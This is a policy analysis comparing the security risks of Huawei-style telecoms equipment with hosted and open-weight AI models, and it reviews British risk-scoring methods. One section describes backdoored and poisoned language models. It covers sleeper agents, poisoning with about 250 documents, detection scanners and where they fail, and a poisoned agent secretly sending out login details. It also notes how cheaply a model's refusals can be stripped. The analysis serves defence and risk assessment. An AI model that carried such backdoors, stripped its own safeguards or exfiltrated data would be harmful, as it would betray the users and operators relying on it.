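| Demonstrated weakness | Coding models (Help Net Security) | Code quality varies with the apparent user | May 2026 | Three of four Chinese models did worse for US government users | Controlled experiment | Repetition by a disinterested laboratory |
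| Demonstrated capability, extent disputed | Classified US systems (Associated Press) | Government test using Mythos | Reported June 2026 | Found some flaws within hours | Official claim without published support | Number of systems; whether it exploited the flaws |
| No significant effect found | Laboratory novices (randomised trial) | AI help with laboratory tasks | 2026, with mid-2025 models | No significant effect on the main measure | Controlled experiment | Newer models; trained scientists |
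| Projected harm | Non-state groups build biological weapons (Moolenaar's letter) | Step-by-step instructions from AI | No period stated | Harm from such weapons | Official claim without published support | Probability; evidence of real help |

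## Compare the properties that make a technology hard to secure

The evidence files record what has happened and what testers have found, but a buyer also needs to know how hard a product would be to check, control and replace if something went wrong. Eight properties affect this, and an assessor can measure most of them before the buyer signs a contract. For AI, each property needs separate values for a hosted model, an open-weight model and an agent. An agent has the weaknesses of the hosted or open-weight model it runs on, plus any that come from its tools.

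### Whether anyone can inspect it

An assessor should measure how much of the product an inspector can examine and how often the inspector finds deliberately hidden faults. Testers measure this detection rate by planting faults and counting how many the inspector finds.

British inspectors could read Huawei's source code but could not reliably match it to the software running in the network. Open-weight models present the opposite problem. A company can compare hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a file, to confirm that it has exactly the file the developer published, but nobody can tell from reading that file what the model will do.

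A programmer who wanted to steal customer records would have to put an instruction in the source code, such as "if a message contains this phrase, send the account to this address". Even if the instruction were well disguised, an inspector could in principle find it and work out what it does. A model's weights contain no such line, because training gradually adjusts billions of numbers until the model gives the desired answers. Any hidden rule the model learns depends on many of those numbers, which also help produce its ordinary answers.

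Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An attacker can add malicious code to the files that load and run a model, and ordinary malware scanners look for such code. An attacker can instead train hidden behaviour into the weights, which leaves no malicious code for those scanners to find.

Researchers can look inside a model, but the results are hard to interpret. *LLM Forensics* (Inria, 2026) studied small models that switched from English to French or German when they met a trigger. It found internal features that separated prompts containing the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Removing some of those features stopped the switch, but others had no control over it. An inspector could therefore find features that recognise a trigger without finding the ones that cause the model's response to it.

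A customer can test a hosted model only by sending it questions and studying the answers. Testing an agent also requires checking its instructions, stored memory and tools, all of which may change afterwards.

### Research on planted behaviour

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained what they called sleeper agents, models that behaved helpfully until they met a certain condition. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains that such models pass standard safety evaluations because the condition can be as ordinary as the current year appearing in the prompt. The hidden behaviour, known as a backdoor, survived several kinds of safety training. The researchers had planted it themselves, so the work did not show that any company had sold a model with one.

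*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied how many documents an outsider would need to slip into a model's training data. The researchers trained 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger and then random gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in their input if they were trained on 250 of these documents, but none did with 100.

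In these experiments, the percentage of the training data that an attacker controlled hardly mattered. The 250 documents were only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage, which would make large models harder to poison.

Anyone who can get 250 web pages into a developer's training data could attempt this, so the finding applies to American models as much as Chinese ones. It adds less to the case against a hostile developer, who controls all the training data and doesn't need to limit the number of poisoned pages. The attack was also fairly harmless, and the models were small compared with Moonshot's Kimi K2 models, which have about a trillion parameters. In separate experiments, Souly and colleagues poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and the trigger then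 made the model comply. They also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages.

Detection improved in 2026. In February, Microsoft published a scanner that looks for three signs of a backdoor. A poisoned model tends to concentrate on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. It also tends to repeat fragments of the data used to poison it. Finally, part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the whole phrase.

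*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models that gave a fixed response (88 per cent) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish the false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have a 5 to 6 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13. The scanner did less well when the hidden behaviour varied, as when a model writes insecure code. Microsoft tested it only on models with up to 14 billion parameters. It also needs the model's files, so customers of a hosted model cannot use it.

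*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test with about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion parameters. The defender knows what bad behaviour to look for but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. The best method tried about 24,000 candidate triggers, ranked them by how often each set off the behaviour, and found the planted trigger wherever the backdoor worked well.

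But the researchers had put the planted trigger on the list of candidates, which a real defender could not do. There are about 14 trillion possible three-word triggers in a vocabulary of 24,000 words. Some of the backdoors had no trigger phrase. For example, one made a model write negatively about a famous person whenever that person came up. Hughes and colleagues concluded that no method reliably finds every backdoor, although a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak deserves suspicion.

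Other methods provide partial warnings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that ranks phrases by how likely they are to be triggers. When the trigger was "DEPLOYMENT", it ranked phrases such as "deploy" highest. None of those phrases set off the backdoor, but an inspector would know where to look next. Researchers have also built monitors that use a model's internal activity to detect when it is about to misbehave. In tests on sleeper agents, one such monitor scored a bad case higher than a good one more than 99 per cent of the time.

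This kind of monitor may suit agents better than a one-time scan, because an agent can do harm without its user noticing. In *SilentCall* (2026), a poisoned agent used a tool to send out login details while giving the user its normal answer. An operator therefore needs to log what an agent does as well as what it writes.

An assessor can now record a detection rate for simple backdoors in small open-weight models, which was not possible in 2024. The rate for the large models that companies buy is unknown. The British inspectors' published findings on Huawei covered the quality of its code and included no comparable rate, so telecoms has no clear advantage in backdoor detection.

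### Whether the supplier keeps access after delivery

You can measure supplier access by listing everyone who can change the product, see its data or stop it after delivery, and noting which of these actions the customer must approve. You can also disconnect the supplier and see how long the product keeps working. A radio unit would normally keep working for a while, but without security fixes. A hosted model would stop at once, while a downloaded model could run for years. An agent would stop if it lost its model or an essential tool.

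A developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Beijing could order Huawei to send out a harmful update during a crisis. In a downloaded model, however, any harmful behaviour would have to be in the weights already, and its trigger would have to be something that somebody could deliver or that would occur by itself.

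Dangerous flaws are also harder to fix in models that people can download. If researchers find a flaw in a hosted model, the provider can correct it for every customer that day, but nobody can correct all the downloaded copies of a model.

A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China (November 2026) argues that a company that adopts a model also brings in its developers' priorities and choices. That is true, but the developers' influence ends at the download unless the company returns for the next version, as many will because it is usually better. The report adds that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares developers who give away the weights and sell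 the services around them to Huawei's strategy in telecoms. The assessor should record a customer's dependence on future versions separately from a supplier's power to alter the current one.

### The cost and time of removal

The best public figures on the cost of removal come from the American "rip and replace" programme, which pays mostly small and rural carriers to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. The first estimate, in 2020, was $1.8 billion. By February 2022 carriers had applied for $5.6 billion, according to The Verge's *The cost of ripping and replacing Chinese cellular equipment has ballooned*.

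The FCC, the American telecoms regulator, approved estimates of $4.98 billion, but Congress had provided only $1.9 billion. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, which brought the funding to nearly 2.8 times the first estimate. The FCC repaid the loan in September 2026 after raising money from a spectrum auction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026).

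Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) reports that carriers had completed 13 of 126 projects by December 2025 and 53 by June 2026. Most projects had a deadline of 8 May 2026, and most of those that missed it received extensions. By late May the FCC had approved claims worth $1.49 billion, about 30 per cent of the money available, according to its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Carriers blamed the early shortage of funds, supply delays, a lack of workers and bad weather. The slow progress therefore partly reflects how Congress funded the work, and only partly how hard radio equipment is to replace.

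Britain and Germany set different deadlines for different parts of the network.

| Country | Decision | Deadline for the core | Deadline for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (small carriers) | Law enacted in 2020 | May 2026, with extensions | The same |
| Britain | July 2020 | End of 2023 | End of 2027 for all Huawei 5G equipment |
| Germany | July 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2029 for critical management software |

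Under a timetable agreed with the German government, mobile operators must replace the software that manages Huawei and ZTE equipment outside the core network, but they can keep the antennas. This is meant to end the suppliers' control of the network at a much lower cost than removing all their equipment. An assessor should ask whether a partial removal like this would be enough before estimating the cost of a full one.

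### The House report's argument about removing AI models

The two House committees say AI is following the path of Huawei and ZTE, whose equipment spread because it was cheap and worked well. They argue AI will be harder to remove because a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". A product may then carry the original model's behaviour without naming the model's developer.

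A company using Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, could easily have had a Chinese model in its software without knowing. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). That article covers roughly the first 20 pages of the 50-page House report.

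The committees investigated three companies over seven months. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in customer support, where one assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on a more than trivial scale, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. Neither company had commercial agreements with Chinese developers, so payment records would not have shown that they used the models.

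The committees reached five main findings:

- American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models, and much of that use is hard to trace
- low cost, customisation and strong performance attract them
- much of China's progress comes from copying American models, and American firms sell data to Chinese developers
- China uses open-weight models to make other countries dependent on it
- the risks are growing, and ordinary tests may miss some of them

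The evidence for the first two is good. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the preceding year. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60 per cent of American requests, measured in tokens, on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. Neither figure is a share of all AI use in the US, because developers may download models they never use and OpenRouter's figures exclude models that companies run on their own machines.

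The fifth finding is weaker. Uren (2026), in *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models*, calls the report "a bit handwavy" on the specific risks to companies. He points out that any AI system may have faults that tests miss, wherever its developer is based. He thinks the larger danger is commercial, that American companies will have no good alternative to cheap Chinese models. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything a model produces as untrusted, checks the model's files against their hashes and uses several overlapping safeguards. But Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies will always neglect security to save money.

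The committees' own evidence also weakens their claim about removal. DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. The committees describe months of work for AI and years for telecoms. DoorDash had a reason to reassure a hostile committee, but its account is plausible. ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* reports that the company compared a pairing of Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 with the models its code reviewer was then using, and that the new pairing did better at lower cost. A company that already runs such comparisons can probably change models again. Cursor has told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

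An assessor can clarify the disagreement by separating the time needed to find a product from the time needed to replace it. Suppose an operator can list all its Huawei radio units in a week but needs four years to replace them. Suppose it also needs a year to discover a renamed Chinese AI model inside a supplier's software, and then a month to replace it. The operator could cut those 13 months sharply by making suppliers declare which models they use, but a similar list of radio units would save it at most a week.

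The committees recommend such a declaration, which they call an AI bill of materials. It would address the part of their argument with the strongest evidence.

A hosted model is usually the easiest to replace, since the customer can send its requests to another provider and test the results. An agent takes longer to replace because its instructions may work well only with one model, and the operator must also cancel all of the agent's passwords and permissions.

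### Ease of copying

A radio unit is hard to copy because someone who steals the design still needs a factory, components and people who know how to make it. Assessors can fairly compare technologies by how much a second working copy costs and whether the owner can disable that copy later.

Copying an open-weight model costs little more than the storage, and nobody can disable the copy. Anyone with suitable computers can then run it and benefit from the developer's investment in training. Hosted models are better protected. A rival can imitate one by collecting its answers, as American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of doing, but this takes many requests, and the provider can close any accounts it catches.

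Someone who copies an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards. The House report says that Zhipu's newest model can build complete cyberattacks by itself. Bot Mutiny estimates that it would cost about $4,400 to reduce the share of requests this model refuses from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. The attacker would pay this once and could then share the altered model for nothing.

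People can also copy an agent's instructions and tools for almost nothing, because these are ordinary text and software. The passwords that let an agent into a company's systems are more valuable to a thief, but the company can cancel them.

### Speed of change

An assessment goes out of date when the product changes or when attackers get better tools. Telecoms assessments can stay current for years because new generations of mobile technology have arrived about once a decade, and operators keep radio equipment for much of that time. The equipment's software changes more often.

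For AI, one important interval is the time open-weight models take to match the best hosted ones. Providers can refuse requests and close accounts while a dangerous ability exists only in hosted models, but people can avoid those controls once a downloadable model has the same ability.

In testimony to Congress in April, Mahmood (2026) cited an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The estimate is only a rough guide to how far open-weight models lag, because not all Chinese models are open-weight and some open-weight models come from other countries. More recently, Qian wrote in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year had consistently put Chinese models months behind. She argues that Americans often mistake China's ambitions or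 isolated successes for a general lead.

The evidence is consistent with Chinese models being roughly five to seven months behind, perhaps at the lower end of that range for cyber operations. The House committees draw a more alarming conclusion, that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month lag in cybersecurity. They cite the American developer's comparison of Zhipu's model with Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release five months before that comparison, and a five-month lag is close to six.

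Britain gave operators about seven and a half years to remove Huawei equipment. If open-weight models trail hosted models by seven months, they could catch up with the hosted models of the day about 13 times in that period. An assessor who approves an operator's defences because only a few hosted models could defeat them should therefore review that decision within months.

AI products also change at different speeds. A downloaded model stays the same until its operator replaces it, so a test result remains valid for that copy. A provider may change a hosted model without telling its customers, who then need to repeat their tests. An agent can change even when its model does not, because its memory grows and the websites it reads change.

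### Range of uses

Assessors can measure a product's range of uses by listing every job it does and what it could damage in each. A 5G radio unit does one main job, connecting devices to the network. Its failure could affect hospitals, shops and emergency calls, but a laboratory can test it against published technical standards.

The three companies in the House investigation used Chinese models for customer service, coding and taking inventory. No laboratory could anticipate everything that customers will ask a model to do. The same model may also pose very different risks within one company. An error is a nuisance when the model is summarising restaurant reviews, but could enable theft when it is reviewing code for a payment system.

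Hosted and open-weight models are similar in this respect, although anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it for uses its developer never intended. For agents, permissions matter more than the number of uses. An agent that can only read one folder is safer than one that can send emails and change accounts, even if both run on the same model. The assessor can therefore start by listing the agent's permissions, which are far fewer than the things a user might ask it to do.

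### Concentration in few suppliers

Economists measure concentration by squaring each supplier's market share and adding the results. The total is 1 if one company supplies everything and falls towards 0 as more companies share the market. An operator that buys equally from Huawei, Nokia and Ericsson has a score of 3 × (⅓)², or 0.33. If it drops Huawei and divides its purchases between the other two, the score rises to 0.5. The operator is then safer from orders that Beijing might give Huawei, but it would lose half its supply, instead of a third, if Nokia or Ericsson failed.

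Open-weight models look much less concentrated when counted by company. DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. If a company used six developers' models equally, its score would be 6 × (⅙)², or 0.17. But the score by country would be 1, because one government could give orders to all six developers. An assessor should calculate the score by company when the concern is bankruptcy and by country when it is state interference.

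The best open-weight models come mostly from China. In the latest ranking that the committees reviewed, the highest-ranked American model was tenth, behind six Chinese models. The best hosted models are mostly American. A British operator can choose among several American providers, but its access to all of them depends on US export policy, as Britain's AI Security Institute found when it lost access to Mythos in June 2026.

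Different developers may also train on the same web pages, so poisoned pages could affect several models at once. An agent depends on the suppliers of its tools as well. An operator that keeps two models ready may still rely on one company for the software that connects them to its systems.

### Usefulness for defence

If assessors count only dangers, they will tend to reject even useful security tools. They can measure a tool's benefit by how many more flaws defenders find and fix with it in a given period, and should also record whether attackers get the same help.

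Telecoms networks help defenders mainly by letting them see traffic. Lumen, for example, could uncover Volt Typhoon's hidden network partly because it operates a large network itself. A single radio unit adds little to the traffic defenders can see.

Advanced AI models can help defenders more directly. The House Homeland Security Committee has argued that federal agencies should be able to use advanced American models to find and patch vulnerabilities. A provider can give defenders early access to a hosted model while keeping it from others. Providers can't restrict an open-weight model this way, but a hospital or operator can use it on confidential records without sending those records to anyone.

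Finding flaws faster helps only if someone fixes them, and Salt Typhoon got into networks through flaws that operators could already have fixed. If a model finds 500 flaws a month and the operator can repair only 50, an attacker with a similar model can make more use of the other 450 than the operator can. An AI agent might speed up the repairs, but only if the operator lets it change important systems, where a mistake could cause an outage.

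### Three purchases compared

Suppose the mobile operator with 40,000 customers is considering three purchases. The first is a 5G radio unit from a supplier that a foreign state could direct. The second is a hosted American model for customer service. The third is a Chinese open-weight model for the same work, which the operator would run on its own servers with no outside connection. The last column shows which purchase is worst for the operator on each property.

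| Property | 5G radio unit | Hosted model | Downloaded model | Least favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | A laboratory can test it and may be able to read its source code | The operator sees only answers | The operator has the weights; scanners find some backdoors | Hosted model |
| Supplier access | Updates, which the operator can test first | Constant; the provider sees customers' messages and can change or stop the model | None after the download | Hosted model |
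| Removal | Years across a whole network | Days to months | Days to months if the operator knows where it is | Radio unit |
| Copying | Requires a factory | Rivals can imitate it from its answers | Anyone can copy it, and nobody can recall it | Downloaded model |
| Speed of change | Hardware lasts for years | May change without notice | Fixed until the operator replaces it | Hosted model |
| Range of uses | One main job | Very wide | Very wide | Both models |
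| Concentration | Few large manufacturers | Several providers, mostly under one government | Many developers, mostly under one government | Radio unit |
| Defence | Little direct help | Strong; the provider can favour defenders | Useful for private data; attackers can use it too | Radio unit |

The radio unit and the hosted model each rank worst on three properties, the downloaded model ranks worst on one, and there is a tie on range of uses. These counts don't show that the downloaded model is the safest, because the properties are not equally important and the operator does not bear all the harm. If criminals remove the safeguards from another copy of the model and use it to attack a bank, this operator loses nothing. A government would therefore give ease of copying much more weight than the operator would.

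The order also depends on which harm the operator fears. If it fears a wartime shutdown, the radio units are the worst choice because the operator could not replace hundreds of them in time. The hosted model's provider could cut off service just as suddenly, but the operator might have another model working within days. If the operator worries more about someone reading its customers' messages, the hosted model is the worst of the three, and the downloaded model is the best as long as it has no way to send data out.

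The operator can easily break that last condition. If they later turn the downloaded model into an agent that can email customers, a backdoor in the weights could make it email out those customers' records.

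## Rank the risks with official scales and criteria

An operator can compare three products property by property, but a government has to rank the risks from telecoms and AI against floods, pandemics and everything else it spends money to prevent. Britain scores such risks for likelihood and impact, the European Union sorts technologies by three criteria, and American agencies have assessed AI separately for each sector of critical infrastructure. None of these methods scores telecoms and AI on the same scale.

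### How Britain scores a national risk

Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The current edition, published on 14 July 2026, has 95 entries, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), each risk belongs to the department that deals with the subject day to day. For a cyber attack on telecoms, this is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its officials consult experts and write a reasonable worst-case scenario. In the current pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill.

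The officials then estimate how likely the scenario is and put it in one of five bands: below 0.2 per cent, 0.2 to 1 per cent, 1 to 5 per cent, 5 to 25 per cent, and above 25 per cent. They also score its impact as minor, limited, moderate, significant or catastrophic. They consider harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment, and the most severe of these harms determine the score. An attack that stopped emergency calls for a week could therefore score highly even if it cost little money.

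Finally, panels of experts, each with an independent chair, challenge the result to prevent groupthink. But a panel can still approve a careful score for the wrong scenario. Before Covid-19, officials based their worst-case pandemic on influenza. They have since widened their planning to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread.

An assessor should quote the numbers rather than the verbal labels. The guide calls a 5 to 25 per cent chance of a pandemic "High", while Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports the label for the same band as "highly unlikely".

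### The scores for a telecoms attack and the loss of transatlantic cables

The Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack*, an entry from the previous edition, describes a sophisticated attack on a major telecoms provider. Millions of customers, including some on other networks that route through the provider, lose internet access and voice calls. People with neither a landline nor a mobile connection cannot call 999. The disruption could last up to 72 hours, or extend to weeks or months, and full recovery could take years if engineers suspect that the attackers have tampered with equipment. Britain had not had an attack on this scale, although the one on Kyivstar in Ukraine came close.

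In the second scenario, someone damages, over several hours, all the transatlantic cables connecting Britain. According to the Cabinet Office's *Total loss of transatlantic telecommunications cables*, the internet would start recovering within hours as operators reroute traffic, but repairs would take at least several months. Satellites could replace only a fraction of the lost capacity.

The table gives the 2026 scores for the categories that contain these scenarios. For comparison, it also includes digital resilience failure, a pandemic, and AI, which has no score. The fourth column shows each band as an annual chance.

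| Entry | Period | Likelihood in that period | Equivalent chance per year | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks on infrastructure, including telecoms | Two years | 5 to 25% | 2.5 to 13.4% | Moderate |
| Conventional attacks on infrastructure, including transatlantic cables | Two years | 1 to 5% | 0.5 to 2.5% | Significant |
| Digital resilience failure, such as a global IT outage | Five years | 5 to 25% | 1.0 to 5.6% | Significant |
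| Pandemic | Five years | 5 to 25% | 1.0 to 5.6% | Catastrophic |
| AI | None | No score | No score | No score |

Neither telecoms scenario has its own place on the main grid. Officials average the scores of several scenarios in each category, so the "moderate" for telecoms also reflects attacks on other kinds of infrastructure. This can hide large differences between scenarios. The Record pointed out that the 2023 edition rated cyber attacks on infrastructure as moderate overall, but a total failure of the electricity grid as catastrophic. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the new scenarios for attacks on data centres, water companies and police systems all have the same score, probably because of this averaging.

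A moderate impact means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. For telecoms, an assessor can start with the category score, but needs the scenario's own consequences to judge whether the scenario is typical of its category.

### Two years for attacks, five years for accidents

Officials estimate the chance of a malicious event over two years and of any other event over five, because malicious threats can change much faster. The same likelihood band therefore covers a different period for an attack than for an accident.

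If the annual chance of an event is p and the years are independent, the chance of at least one event in n years is P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). An attack with a 5 to 25 per cent chance over two years has an annual chance between 1 − 0.95^(1/2) and 1 − 0.75^(1/2), or about 2.5 to 13.4 per cent. An accident in the same band, but over five years, has an annual chance between 1 − 0.95^(1/5) and 1 − 0.75^(1/5), or about 1.0 to 5.6 per cent.

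An attack is therefore about two and a half times as likely in any one year as an accident at the same point in the same band. If officials assessed attacks over five years, any attack with more than about an 11 per cent chance over two years would have more than a 25 per cent chance and move into the top band.

These figures are approximate because the years are not fully independent. An operator that suffers an attack will probably improve its defences, while other attackers may copy a method that worked.

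### Objections to risk matrices

The grid that combines likelihood and impact is called a risk matrix. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined mathematically whether such grids rank risks in the right order. He measured each risk by multiplying its likelihood by its harm.

Cox began with a modest requirement, which he called weak consistency. Every risk in a matrix's red (highest-priority) squares should be larger than every risk in its green (lowest-priority) squares. He proved that a matrix cannot meet this requirement if a red square and a green square share an edge.

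For example, a green square and a neighbouring red one might both cover likelihoods of 5 to 25 per cent, with the green square covering costs just below £1 billion and the red one costs just above it. A green risk with a 24 per cent chance of costing £990 million has an expected cost of about £238 million, while a red risk with a 6 per cent chance of costing £1.01 billion has an expected cost of only about £61 million. The designer therefore has to put a third colour between red and green, but the matrix can still misorder risks in neighbouring colours.

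Each square also covers a wide range of likelihoods and costs. Cox found that a typical matrix could correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of risks. For the two telecoms categories, suppose the expected cost of the cyber attack is between £12 million (6 per cent of £200 million) and £160 million (20 per cent of £800 million), and that of losing the cables is between £40 million (2 per cent of £2 billion) and £200 million (4 per cent of £5 billion). The cable risk could then be anywhere from a quarter of the cyber risk to about 17 times as large.

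Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than tossing a coin. In his example, likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and more severe events are rarer, with likelihood equal to 0.75 minus severity. The matrix rates a risk low if both values are below 0.5 and medium if only one is. A risk with severity 0.1 and likelihood 0.65 is rated medium, although its size, measured as likelihood times severity, is only 0.065. A risk with severity 0.4 and likelihood 0.35 is rated low, although its size is 0.14. Every low-rated risk in the example is larger than every medium-rated one. The example is artificial, but the worst national disasters also tend to be the rarest.

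He also objects that a matrix leaves out the cost of reducing each risk, so a treasury can't use it to decide where money would do the most good. He adds that two careful assessors may score the same event differently, because they have to choose a single severity for something that could turn out in many ways.

People who use matrices have reasonable replies. Writing down one scenario in detail gives all the assessors the same event to score, although it leaves out extremes that also matter. Many national risks have too little data for an exact probability, and numerical scenario models need assumptions of their own. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* describes the register as a planning tool, not a prediction. A hospital deciding whether to keep a backup generator needs a realistic account of a power cut more than the exact rank of power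 cuts among other risks. Cox himself concluded that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements in them.

The British likelihood bands also avoid some of the trouble, because each of the middle three covers a fivefold range. If the impact levels rise fivefold too, an assessor can number the levels on both scales from 1 to 5 and add each risk's two numbers. Leaving aside the open-ended levels at the top and bottom, a risk whose total is higher by two or more is always at least as large, provided both risks cover the same period. Cyber attacks on infrastructure score 4 + 3 and conventional attacks score 3 + 4, so we can't tell from the matrix which risk is larger.

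Even a single position on the risk matrix can suggest too much precision. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the government's range for a major digital outage runs from 1 per cent to above 25 per cent for likelihood and from moderate to catastrophic for impact, which covers nine of the matrix's 25 squares. I would therefore use the register to choose which telecoms risks to examine more closely, but not to divide a budget between two risks with similar positions.

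### Why AI has no place on the grid

The register covers acute risks, but the government treats AI as a chronic one, like climate change and antibiotic resistance. AI first appeared in the register in 2023, when Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that it was "barely mentioned", according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023).

In July 2025 the UK government published a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 risks and gives none a likelihood band or an impact level. The analysis explains that the "systemic and enduring nature" of chronic risks makes the usual assessment of probability and impact less effective. Officials instead collect evidence on each risk, hold workshops on how it might develop, and map its links to other risks.

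The analysis also suggests how an organisation could do this itself. Staff choose several chronic risks, write short scenarios that combine them, and pick the most challenging scenario. They then work through its consequences over the next 20 years or so and decide what to change now. In one example, AI-designed ransomware makes attacks more frequent and severe while a shortage of skilled workers stops firms hiring enough defenders. A mobile operator could learn a lot from this exercise, but it would not produce a number to compare with the score for a telecoms attack.

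The entry on AI focuses on frontier models. It mentions biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, lost jobs and easier cyber attacks, and links AI to two acute risks: cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. It warns that open-source models could help less sophisticated attackers. It does not describe an AI system breaking into a network without a human attacker, as happened at Hugging Face a year later.

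### How AI is supposed to affect the other scores

AI can still affect the register indirectly. At every update, the officials responsible for a risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, contribute to it or make it worse. The guide gives the example of AI automating cyber attacks, which makes them faster and lets less skilled attackers carry them out.

Suppose DSIT thinks a major telecoms attack has an 8 per cent chance over two years, and then concludes that AI has made such attacks 50 per cent more frequent. The chance rises to about 12 per cent, but the risk stays in the 5 to 25 per cent band. Attacks would have to become about three and a half times as frequent before the risk moved up a band. AI could therefore make telecoms much less safe without changing the published score.

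The scores have changed little. Officials already rated the impact of cyber attacks on infrastructure as moderate in 2023, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*. Counter Terror Business' *What are the threats to critical comms?* gives the same 5 to 25 per cent band for an earlier edition. AI may still have made a difference, since the bands are wide and better defences may have offset some of the danger. Readers would learn more from a sentence in each entry on how far AI had changed the estimate than they do from the band.

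### The separate AI risk register

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Jarvis (2026), the Cabinet Office minister who replied in *Artificial Intelligence*, said that DSIT has its own AI risk register, which covers risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, including loss-of-control scenarios. He did not say that the National Risk Register would include these scenarios, and he gave no likelihoods or impact levels for them.

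The new risks that the government named in July include election interference, attacks on water companies and damage to the gas network, but no loss-of-control scenario.

The government's language changed in October, after the break-ins by AI agents. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major cyber attack similar to Australia's recent healthcare breach, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. "Likely" would fall in the register's top band, above 25 per cent, but Narayan didn't say over what period, and his remark is not an official score.

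He also promised preparations for serious incidents involving autonomous AI. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute is now testing the latest models, after losing access to some of them in June. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, objected that the announcement contained no timetable, new regulatory powers or obligations on developers. The minister may have been right about the danger, but emergency planners still have no published scenario to work from.

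### Should AI be scored like a telecoms attack?

The government has good reasons not to give AI a single score. Likelihood scores apply to events, and AI is a technology. A single score would also combine the risks from a Chinese supplier, a stolen model, a hacker's tool and a runaway agent, which need different remedies. If officials counted AI-assisted attacks under both AI and cyber attacks, they would count the same harm twice. Making every department consider AI may also work better than leaving it to one.

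These reasons apply to AI as a whole, but not to every event that AI could cause. The government treats climate change as a chronic risk but scores heatwaves and floods separately. It could likewise keep AI as a chronic risk and add an acute scenario in which AI agents break into a telecoms operator and disrupt its service. Like a human attack, this would have a beginning, a target and a measurable impact.

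Under the present arrangement, the owners of existing risks can record how AI helps a human attacker, but they may have no obvious place to record an AI agent that breaks into a system on its own. Officials would first have to decide whether to treat the agent's break-in as malicious. That decision would determine whether they assess its likelihood over two years or five, and a 20 per cent chance over two years is about 43 per cent over five.

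Timing is also a problem. The current Chronic Risks Analysis says that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months. The government now reassesses acute risks regularly, but it has promised the next Chronic Risks Analysis only by the end of this Parliament, which could be 2029.

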